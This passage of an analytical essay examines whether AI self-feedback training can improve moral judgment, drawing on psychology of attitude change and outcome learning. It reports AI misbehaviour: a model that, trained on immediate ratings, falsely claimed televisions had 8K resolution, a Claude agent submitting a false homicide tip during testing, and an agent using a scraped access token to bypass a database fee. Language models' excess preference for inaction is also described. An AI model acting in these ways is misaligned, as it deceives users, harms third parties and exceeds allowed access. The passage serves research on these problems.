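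The proofs assume that the model always keeps some minimum confidence in its most probable answer, and that this answer always leads the next most probable one by some margin. More importantly, the theorem about a single round says that a model fails when it gives its most probable answer a probability of one half or less. Neither this definition nor κ depends on whether that answer is correct.

A small calculation shows why this matters. With this reward and a penalty for moving away from the previous model, the best solution in each round is

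π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1+β)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose there are two possible replies to the manager's request, and the model prefers the cruel one by 60 percent to 40. With β = 0.1, its probability rises to 74 percent after ten rounds, 94 percent after twenty and 99.9 percent after thirty. Meanwhile κ falls from 1.67 to almost 1, as the theory promises. If the model had started with a 60 percent preference for the kind reply, the same equations would have made it reliably kind.

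The guarantees therefore fit quite well with the pessimistic account from He and colleagues. Both describe a model becoming more confident in what it already favoured, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about the starting point. Even if sixty models all converged, each could become more certain of its own favourite answers without the models agreeing on a single one. Constitutional AI also uses a different reward, which comes from a judge applying a constitution, so the proofs don't show that it converges, let alone on good values.

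### People who only think about it

People can also grow surer of a view without learning anything new. The psychologist Abraham Tesser studied this from the early 1970s and reviewed the findings in *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978). In one experiment, participants heard a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted participants did.

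Tesser's explanation was that people use their organised knowledge of a subject to generate further thoughts that fit their first reaction and to reinterpret whatever doesn't fit. This predicts a larger effect when someone knows more about the subject. In his study with Christopher Leone, thinking polarised men's opinions of football tackles more than women's, and women's opinions of clothes more than men's.

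The effect has limits that matter when applying it to AI. It was weaker when people had the thing they were judging in front of them. Charles Judd and Cynthia Lusk found in 1984 that people who judge something on several unrelated dimensions can become more moderate when they think about it, and Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1991) found less polarisation among people whose own values conflicted on the issue. The manager cares about both frankness and kindness, so an evening's thought might make her less sure of herself. These studies also lasted only minutes, and nobody has had people rethink the same opinion 600 times.

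The pattern matches the calculation with the two replies, but the cause is different. Tesser's participants came up with new supporting thoughts, while a log-probability reward strengthens a preference without any. A closer match would be a model that writes reasons for its verdict and then trains on them. If Tesser's explanation applied to such a model, letting it reason for longer would make its scores more extreme on simple questions and less extreme where its principles conflict. A developer could test this before training.

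### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy for a run that improves and then declines is early stopping, which means testing the model at intervals on separate cases with reliable answers and keeping the version that did best. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO for this, about 174 problems. That was enough, since accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same step. Early stopping still required correct answers to those problems, although they were never used in the reward.

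Two of their other remedies needed fewer answers. In one, the untrained model voted on every problem in advance, and training used these fixed labels. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the votes. In the other, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, and the collapse came much later than it had with the full set. They could find the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those where the model's answers agreed most often. But in ethics, a model's answers may agree most where it has absorbed a common prejudice, so this remedy could select the wrong cases.

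*When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes getting true labels for a selected part of the training data, which costs much less than labelling all of it. A developer could do the same with moral questions by paying for human verdicts on some of them. This assumes that the human verdicts are better than the model's, and that a person can reach one from the prompt alone.

A developer with no reliable verdicts can still look for warning signs. If the model's own scores jump while its answers to unrelated questions become more alike, something has probably gone wrong. A sudden rise in KL divergence also warrants a closer look. These signs are best at catching spectacular failures. A model that slowly became more indulgent towards cruel managers, in fluent and varied prose, might show none of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures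 in training make a particular trait more common. This could help to catch such slow changes, though someone would still have to decide that indulgence was a trait worth measuring.

Detecting a small effect also takes many verdicts. In the invented case where faults grow by 2 percent a round, they rise from 5 to 5.5 percent of answers in five rounds. For that change to be twice the typical chance variation, the developer would need reliable verdicts on about 7,600 answers. After fifty rounds the share would be 13.5 percent, and 200 answers would be plenty. It therefore takes less work to keep checkpoints, test repeatedly with a modest set of cases, and go back to an earlier one when the trend is clear than to try to establish the direction at the start.

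With moral questions, there may also be no single best place to stop. Shafayat and colleagues could use any of their test sets to decide when to stop, because scores on all of them peaked together. Suppose that reviewers who prize frankness think the model's messages were best at step 200, while reviewers who prize kindness prefer those from step 500. More verdicts from both groups would locate the two peaks more precisely, but the developer would still have to choose between them.

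## Judging without living with the consequences

The reviewers who prefer the messages from step 200 and those who prefer the ones from step 500 have only read them, and nobody has sent them to anyone. When the manager sends her message, she finds out what effect it has. The report's author may stop bringing her problems, or may thank her a month later for being straight with them. Either way, she learns something she couldn't have learned by rereading the message.

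### How outcomes change the value of an action

In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that people evaluate a possible action in two ways, which reinforcement learning researchers call model-free and model-based. In model-free evaluation, people rely on a value they already attach to that kind of action because of how it turned out before. They can also use model-based evaluation, predicting what the action would lead to this time and evaluating that outcome.

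A simple model-free rule is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[u − Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the value a person attaches to action a, u is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and α sets how fast they learn. Suppose the manager values blunt messages at +4, but each one she sends has an outcome worth −6, because the recipient retaliates by hiding bad news from her and she feels guilty. With α = 0.2, the value falls to 2, then to 0.4, then to −0.88. After three such messages she is reluctant to send another. If the recipients had been grateful, the value would have stayed positive. (The numbers are invented.)

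The model-based calculation is

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) V(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, V(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum covers all the possible outcomes. This value can change without any new experience. If the manager hears that the author's father has just died, she can predict that bluntness will go badly this week.

Model-free values would explain why people dislike doing things that resemble harm even when they know nobody will get hurt. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues had participants perform pretend violence, such as shooting an experimenter with a gun they knew was harmless. The participants' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing, a sign of greater stress.

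Another experiment, covered in Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn*, found more evidence of model-based evaluation. Participants learned which choices brought them money and which gave another person electric shocks. A model that tracked expected money and expected shocks separately predicted their choices better than one that combined past outcomes into a single value for each option. People may therefore rely on predicted outcomes while they are still learning what a choice does, and on stored values for familiar acts like pointing a gun.

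How people feel after they act also predicts what they do later. In a 2003 study by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au, some people made a selfish offer in a bargaining game. Those who felt guilty about it were much more likely than those who didn't to make a generous offer a week later. The guilt may have made them more generous, or they may have been more considerate to begin with.

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, was fairly optimistic about moral intuitions acquired in these ways. If they come from sophisticated learning, they may contain a lot of information about what tends to hurt or help people, even when the person who has them can't explain them. Greene (2017) replied that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically wrong intuitions. A stored value reflects the circumstances in which it was learned, so someone who learned frankness in a team of old friends may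 misjudge how frank to be with a new employee.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that a philosopher who knows an intuition was learned must still give reasons to trust it. Learning may not explain all of moral judgment. The 2018 handbook chapter *Moral Learning* finds significant limits in accounts based on habit, emotional attunement and statistical learning.

### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

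*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) tested whether people change how they make moral decisions when they see the results. In four experiments, 2,328 participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and weighing costs and benefits favored the other. Each participant made 13 decisions and learned the outcome of each before facing the next dilemma. Some participants saw better results when they followed the rule, and others when they weighed costs and benefits.

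Participants moved towards whichever approach was working. Computer models of their choices suggested that many were learning about the approach itself, not just about particular acts. Someone who saw a lie turn out badly might follow a rule in a later dilemma that had nothing to do with lying. The learning also carried over to decisions about donating real money. An earlier version of the paper, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), reports that it also carried over to a standard questionnaire on utilitarian views.

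This result is striking because, in experiments by Stanley and colleagues, most people kept their decision whatever reasons they read. The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove that outcomes are more persuasive than arguments. But they suggest that people's moral views are less fixed than the research on reasons implies.

The experiments don't show that the participants' views improved. The researchers decided which approach would succeed, and participants who saw different outcomes learned opposite lessons. If one approach is generally right, some participants learned to do the wrong thing.

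What people learn also depends on whose outcomes they notice. In *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, a talk on this research, Lieder (2026) reports that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others later give them more consideration, while people who attend mainly to the effects on their own group become more tribal. Guiding people through the most significant consequences of a past decision reduced this bias and made them more willing to help strangers.

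### Living under a principle

Whole societies can also learn from outcomes. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how to tell whether a change in a society's norms is progress without assuming that the new norms are right. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people changed their norms through a process of learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Such processes include reducing bias and experiments in living, in which people adopt a principle and find out what life under it is like.

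Anderson (2015), whose main case is the abolition of slavery, argues that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the moral biases that racism and inequality had entrenched in America. A slaveholder could sincerely accept the Golden Rule and still find a reason why it didn't apply to the people he owned.

*The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States reorganised labour after emancipation. Many planters had predicted that freed people wouldn't work unless forced. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. A planter could call this a failure, but for the people who had left, it was much of the point of being free. Anderson argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of their work were critical in shaping how societies came to understand freedom.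 On this account, experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

One could object that sugar output has no bearing on whether one person may own another. The experiments could refute factual claims made in defense of slavery, but the right not to be owned never depended on those claims. Anderson sees principles as tools for settling conflicts between people, so she thinks it is proper to test them by how they work in practice. Even someone who rejects this view can accept that many slaveholders' moral views rested on false predictions about what freed people would do, and that events could show those predictions were wrong.

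### A reward that depends only on the text

In self-feedback training, the judge reads a prompt and an answer and returns a reward. The training update uses this reward but not what would happen if someone acted on the answer. If the answer is a message, the update is the same whether the recipient resigns or is grateful, and training is usually over before anyone receives a message.

If a judge's verdict v replaces the outcome u in the manager's learning rule, the value of a blunt message moves towards v and then stays there. If the verdict is +4, the value stays at +4 once it gets there, however many people resign.

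A judge can still take consequences into account by predicting how a recipient would react and scoring the answer accordingly. This resembles Cushman's model-based evaluation. Training then makes the favoured kind of answer habitual, much as experience gives a person a stored value. But a person who predicts wrongly can be surprised by the result, whereas the loop stores wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

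A real consequence can change the model only if someone notices it, connects it with the model's answer and reports it to a person who can act, and a developer then turns the report into training data. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten hurt recipients suspects that a model wrote the message, one in ten of those reports it, and the developer uses half of the reports. Then 10,000 hurtful messages would produce 50 training examples.

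The examples that reached the developer would also be unrepresentative. People who receive a cruel message know that something is wrong, but those who receive a kind message that never mentions their error have nothing to complain about. The harm appears later, when they write a fourth faulty report. A developer who trained on complaints could therefore make the model steadily gentler without learning that it had become too vague.

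### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited purchases, logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model submitted a tip about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

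The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This saved detectives' time, but it also meant that none of them could complain about the tip. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October and called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic is now modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

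The test shows how slowly news of a consequence can reach a developer, even one with the full record of what the model did. It didn't involve self-feedback training, so it doesn't show what that training does to a model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this case among several that had minimal real-world impact. Such cases are easy to miss because nobody outside the company has a reason to report them.

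More serious actions can also go unnoticed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

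### Written records and completed tasks

A model's training text contains other people's objections. It also includes memoirs, court judgments and letters to advice columnists, which describe far more consequences than any one person lives through. Participants in the experiments by Maier and colleagues also learned about outcomes without living through them, so secondhand information is not a problem in itself.

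But those participants learned the consequences of their own decisions, whereas the records in a model's training text describe the consequences of other people's, often in different circumstances. A judge can use these records to predict what an action will lead to, but not to find out that the prediction was wrong this time. There are also fewer records for new kinds of action. For example, not many people have written about the effects of an AI model inventing tasks on random websites.

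Models trained as agents do get feedback from the outcomes of their actions. A coding agent, for example, can earn a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Unlike a model's verdict on a text, this reward depends on something outside the model, but it usually measures whether the agent completed its task, not whether it harmed anyone.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October disclosure as persistence, in which Claude gets around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case that Bot Mutiny recounts, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. A reward based only on the finished analysis would count this as a success, because it would leave out the agency's loss. Anthropic hasn't shown that such rewards caused the behaviour,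 but they wouldn't discourage it.

### Rating advice after the purchase

A developer can also show the judge a simulated consequence before asking for a verdict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They proposed it because when users rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they get it, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic.

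Let s be the true state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) how well things will go for the user on average. An immediate rating reflects

E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

and a hindsight rating reflects

E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The chatbot's answer can change the user's beliefs, so an immediate rating rewards the chatbot for misleading the user. If the separate model's prompt leaves out the conversation, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the prediction, even if the separate model is inaccurate.

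The researchers tested the method in an imaginary shop. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which of three products had it. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, chose a product and rated the service, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. A smaller model then trained on 10,000 of these comparisons. The customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

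When the ratings were immediate, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the ratings were given with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two trained chatbots:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
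|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

People rated the more helpful chatbot higher only once they knew whether the product met their needs. The benefits of hindsight training also carried over to other tasks. On a test of how well a model avoids making things up, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

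A language model gave all the ratings used in training, so this is good evidence that a model's verdicts can improve when it sees consequences. But the researchers had listed which televisions in the shop had 8K resolution, so the simulation could use the correct answer. Nobody has a list of how the report's author will react to each possible message. A simulated author's reactions would be guesses, and if the model doesn't recognize that a phrase is humiliating, the simulated author probably won't mind it.

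The shop's advice also affected only the customer, who rated it and ended up with the wrong television. When the manager asks a model for help with an angry message, the person it hurts is the author. If the author quietly does what the manager wants and cries about it at home, the manager could still rate the help as excellent in hindsight. The developer would have to simulate the author's rating too, and then decide how much weight to give it relative to the manager's.

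### When consequences teach the wrong lesson

Real consequences can also mislead, most simply through luck. Suppose that following a moral rule turns out well 60 percent of the time. Over 13 dilemmas, there is still about a 23 percent chance that the rule will fail more often than it succeeds, and someone who learned from those 13 would be likely to abandon a good rule. Training could do better than a person if somebody had collected a thousand real outcomes, because the rule would almost never fail more often than it succeeded over that many cases.

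People also judge decisions by results that nobody could have foreseen, a tendency called outcome bias. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students assess a surgeon's decision to operate. The students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions. A language model judging answers might show the same bias if it saw their outcomes. A developer could test for this by randomly attaching good and bad outcomes to identical answers.

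A more serious problem is that wrongdoing often benefits the people who do it. Slaveholders lived with the consequences of slavery every day, but those consequences included their income, which gave them a reason to go on believing that slavery was right. Enslaved people knew much more about what slavery was like, but had no power to make anyone act on that knowledge.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from retaliation. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported experiments from 16 cities in which people gave money to a common fund and could pay to fine each other. In some cities, participants often fined people who had given more than the participants themselves. Someone who learned only from these fines would learn to be less generous.

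### Information and stakes

A person who lives with the consequences of a decision finds out what happened and has something to gain or lose by it. There is stronger evidence that finding out affects judgment than that having a stake does. Participants in the experiments by Maier and colleagues had nothing to lose in the dilemmas themselves, yet learning the outcomes changed their later choices and what they did with real money. In the shop experiment, people who had used the misleading chatbot lowered their ratings by more than a point when they learned the truth about a product they had only pretended to buy.

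A judge needs to give weight to the consequences as well as know about them. In the experiment with electric shocks, participants learned what their choices did to the other person, but they differed substantially in how much weight they gave to it. Likewise, a report of harm affects training only if the judge's standard counts that harm against the answer. For a model, that weight has to come from the constitution or earlier training.

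Having something at stake changes what people do. In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups of strangers contribute to a shared project. Participants saw what the others had given in every round, but contributions fell when nobody could punish anyone and rose when participants could pay to fine those who gave little. People who give more to avoid a fine haven't necessarily changed their minds about what is fair. Stakes may also affect how carefully people judge, since in Fine's examples, people who expected to work with someone for a prize took more care to judge her accurately.

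None of these studies varies information and stakes separately and then measures moral views. Researchers could do this by repeating the 13 dilemmas with three groups. The first would not learn the outcomes of its decisions, the second would learn them, and the third would learn them and also lose part of its pay whenever a decision hurt someone. If the last two groups changed their views equally, the stakes would add little beyond the information.

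If stakes help people mainly by making them pay attention, a model may not need them, because a program can put a report of the outcome into the judge's prompt every time. But someone still has to collect that report, and it matters whether that person has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic found the false tip in its own records and then had to explain it to an angry police department. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

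## Psychological findings tested on language models

The most direct way to test whether a model shares a human bias is to give it the experiment that revealed the bias in people. Several research groups have done this with moral questions. Their results matter for self-feedback training because a model's existing biases affect how it judges its own answers from the first round.

### GPT-4o's opinion of Putin

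In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, people write an essay defending a view they reject. Afterwards they often move towards that view, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. The best-known explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their opinion, and they relieve the discomfort by changing their opinion. Someone whose boss ordered the essay has an excuse, so they have less reason to change their opinion.

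In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 900 conversations, they had the model write an essay praising Vladimir Putin, an essay criticising him, or a control essay. They then told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin's leadership on four questions. In half of the prompts, they ordered the model to write the essay. In the others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

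The researchers measured the change with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. Compared with the control essay, an essay praising Putin raised the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations when it was ordered and by 2.7 when it was "chosen". Critical essays lowered them by 1.4 and 1.8, respectively.

Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are far larger than in people, but the comparison is misleading. In a human experiment, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from each other. Here one model gave all the ratings, and they varied only because of randomness in its output. Dividing a modest shift in ratings by such a small spread can make the effect look very large.

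Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argued in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that the model was only responding to the text in its prompt. In three versions of the experiment, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it, and the ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Dissonance can't explain the shift when the user supplied the essay, because a person doesn't need to justify an essay that somebody else wrote.

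However, Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between ordered and chosen essays, which had produced the more surprising result. Lehr and colleagues had already used Claude 3.5 to rate the essays, in case the model simply wrote better ones when it had a choice, and differences in quality didn't account for the effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), they added that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offered new data against the criticism. The effect of choice could still come from human writing, in which people who volunteer praise probably go on praising more often than people who praise when told to.

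Whatever the explanation, the shift lasts only as long as the essay is in the prompt. A new conversation starts with the same weights and no essay, whereas a person keeps their changed opinion afterwards. But a judge in self-feedback training always has an answer in its prompt. If that answer argues eloquently for one side, it may bias the verdict towards that side, and using another model's answers wouldn't prevent this. A developer could test for this bias by asking the judge the moral question with and without the answer.

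### Doing nothing and saying no

People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, had the same result. The second used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

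Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing, so testing only the second kind of dilemma would have overstated their altruism.

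The models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose the manager asks "Should I send this message?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should I hold this message back?" A model that answers "no" to both has given contradictory advice. Such rewording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The biases appeared in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the pretrained version or in one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is evidence against the idea that models pick up omission bias from text written by people who have it, because the pretrained version was trained on the same text. Maier suggests that the biases came from training the model to behave as the company and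 its users thought a good chatbot should.

The comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model is harder to question because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. But if the explanation is right, a chat model used as a judge would already lean towards caution. It could then favour replies that advise the user to do nothing, and training on its verdicts would pass that preference on to the model being trained.

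### A larger test of omission bias

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a bigger test from 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone with a view on whether the deer should be killed should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The test counts "no" to both as omission bias.

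Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-4o to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Larger models did better than smaller ones in all three families where the researchers could compare them. The biggest drop was in Llama 3.1, from 49 percent with 8 billion parameters to 11 percent with 70 billion.

These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The eight models in the main comparison averaged 30 percent on these scenarios and 17 percent on a random selection. No people took the test, so the results can't show whether the models are more biased than humans.

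The test also can't distinguish omission bias from a bias toward answering "no", as Cheung and colleagues' results make clear. Doing nothing is always the "no" answer, so a model that answers "no" to every question would score 100 percent for omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction. Adding versions of the questions in which "no" means acting, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two biases.

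Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making eight of the models think before answering. Reasoning step by step lowered the average rate of omission bias, and so did stating a moral principle before applying it to the case. Giving a tentative answer, arguing against it in one sentence and then answering again raised the average rate. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from 55 to 81 percent.

In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, by contrast, arguing against a first factual estimate helped people. The tasks differ, and one sentence may be too little to overturn an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has answered "no", its later reasoning tends to defend that answer. If so, the order of steps in Constitutional AI is worth testing, because there too the model answers before it criticises. Asking the model which principle applies before it writes its draft might work better.

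The two methods that helped made answers more consistent on average, but they also made models answer "yes" to both versions more often. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 3 12B's rate of double "yes" answers rose from 1 to 23 percent, an increase that a developer tracking only omission bias would have missed.

### Reasons given and reasons that mattered

A developer can read a judge's explanations of its verdicts to see what standard it applies, but only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdicts. People often give reasons that did not produce their judgments, as participants in the choice blindness experiments did when they defended answers they had never given.

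*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the explanations and choices of 13 models on moral dilemmas. It classifies them by stage of moral reasoning, a scale from the psychology of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to universal principles. Some of the models justified their choices at a high stage but chose the action typical of a low one. All 13 models were much more uniform across dilemmas than people are, which suggests that they may have learned one way of talking about morality and applied it everywhere.

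A mismatch between the explanation and the choice is a reason to doubt the explanation, but an explanation that matches could still be false. A better test is to change one feature of the case at a time. Suppose a judge marks down the manager's message, and its explanation is that the message calls the author incompetent. If that is the real reason, deleting the insult should raise the score, and changing something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the author's name, should leave the score the same.

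Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to the labels on the options, for example "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models don't hold up. No one would give a label as a moral reason, so when changing the labels reverses a verdict, an explanation based only on duties and lives is incomplete.

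The harm a false explanation does depends on how the model is trained. If only the model's verdict is used as a reward, a false explanation misleads the developer but doesn't enter the training data. If the model also trains on its explanations, it may become more fluent at giving reasons that had nothing to do with its verdicts.

### Pressure, counterexamples and point of view

A good judge should change its verdict in response to good objections but not bad ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models with 972,000 prompts that told the model what experts or most people think. On factual questions, the models followed these nudges more often when the nudge was right (40 percent) than when it was wrong (32 percent). On moral questions, they followed right and wrong nudges equally often (37 percent).

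The moral result is weak evidence because, before any nudge, the models agreed with the test's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, which is close to chance on a two-option test. If their answers were unrelated to the test's labels, "right" and "wrong" nudges would differ only in their labels, and the models would follow both equally often, however well they could tell good advice from bad. The result still shows that merely endorsing an answer can change many moral verdicts. Under misleading nudges, GPT-4o changed 13 percent of the moral answers that had agreed with the test, and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed 68 percent.

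The nudges contained no arguments, so they test Haidt's social persuasion rather than the effect of a counterexample. Horne, Powell and Hummel's surgeon experiment would be easy to adapt. A model would rate the principle about saving lives before and after considering the surgeon case. The researcher should ask for the second rating both in the same conversation and in a new one. If the rating changed only in the same conversation, the case would have influenced the model's next answer without changing its standard.

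Prompts that ask for impartiality need similar controls. A prompt can ask a model to imagine an equal chance of being anyone in a dilemma, as Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked people to do. Neuman proposes comparing a model that has no assigned identity to one told it is rich or poor, and to one told it doesn't know which position it will occupy. A separate version gives it an equal chance of each position. Specifying equal chances matters because someone who maximises their expected welfare under them will reason like a utilitarian, while Rawls wanted to give priority to the worst off.

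Neuman would also use invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves. If a model distributes resources differently when only the groups' names are changed to familiar ones, it is reacting to the names and not to who is worse off.

Even then, a more impartial-sounding answer could be a reaction to the wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models mostly kept their verdicts when superficial details of a story changed, but were highly sensitive to the point of view it was told from. The verdicts depended most on how they were requested. A veil-of-ignorance prompt both changes the point of view and asks for fairness, so researchers should compare it with a prompt that changes the point of view without mentioning fairness.

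### Why matching behaviour proves little

A language model could give the same questionnaire answers as people because the same psychological cause is at work, because it learned from human writing, or because of its chatbot training. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the answers change. For example, if dissonance causes a shift in attitude after an essay is written, the shift should depend on who wrote the essay, but in Cummins and colleagues' experiments it appeared regardless of who had written it.

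The absence of a bias is also hard to interpret. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which examined how well GPT models infer what people think, suggests that the models may be able to make such inferences but don't make them spontaneously when they are uncertain. Likewise, a model could have a human moral bias but not show it because the question didn't trigger it.

A finding about one model also may not hold for another. The 900 conversations with GPT-4o measure that model precisely, but they are a sample of one model. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's rate of omission bias was 6 percent and GPT-4o mini's was 45 percent, though the same company made both. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues found a stronger bias than in people, so even a single model's results can differ between sets of dilemmas. Developers have since replaced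 all four with newer models. Finding no bias in one of those wouldn't refute the original result, and it would be little evidence about the model after it.

### Sorting the findings by cause

Some findings about people hold for any reasoner whose errors in checking an answer are correlated with its errors in producing it. A second guess from the same person adds less than a guess from somebody else, and a person who lacks a piece of knowledge won't notice its absence on rereading. These results occur because the person uses the same information and habits to produce an answer and to check it, so they should also apply to a model that does the same.

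Models may pick up other human tendencies, such as omission bias, stereotypes and sticking to a declared position, from human text or from the people who rate a chatbot's answers. Later training can strengthen a bias, remove it or replace it with something people don't have. Comparing a pretrained model with its chat version, as Cheung and colleagues did, helps to show at which stage of training a bias entered.

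Findings that depend on a body, a reputation, fatigue or a continuous life apply least to language models. A person's anger fades overnight, a speaker blushes at a bad argument, and a manager remembers who stopped talking to them. A model can write about all of this, and a prompt can make it write as if it were tired or ashamed, but leaving it switched off overnight does not change its next verdict.

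An experiment can involve more than one of these causes. Discomfort may drive dissonance in people, but GPT-4o's ratings changed without it. The table lists findings that researchers have tested directly on models, including the experiments on groups.

| Finding | People | Models | Likely cause in models | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an essay changes the writer's opinion | Mainly when they chose to write it | GPT-4o's ratings moved even when the essay was an order, and more when it had a "choice" | The essay in the prompt; the cause of the choice effect is disputed | Within a conversation; the effect on later training is unknown |
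| Preferring inaction | Present | Stronger than in people in four chat models; 6 to 55% of scenarios across 13 models | Chatbot training, at least in Llama 3.1 | Too variable to assume; each judge needs a test |
| Answers depend on yes-no wording | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points | Chatbot training, at least in Llama 3.1 | Human results badly underestimate it |
| Arguing against one's first answer helps | Yes, for factual estimates | Raised omission bias on average | Possibly early commitment to an answer | Not to this bias |
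| Following experts or the majority | Part of Haidt's model | Nine models gave up 10 to 68% of moral answers that had agreed with the test | Unknown | The behaviour does; the human motive may not |
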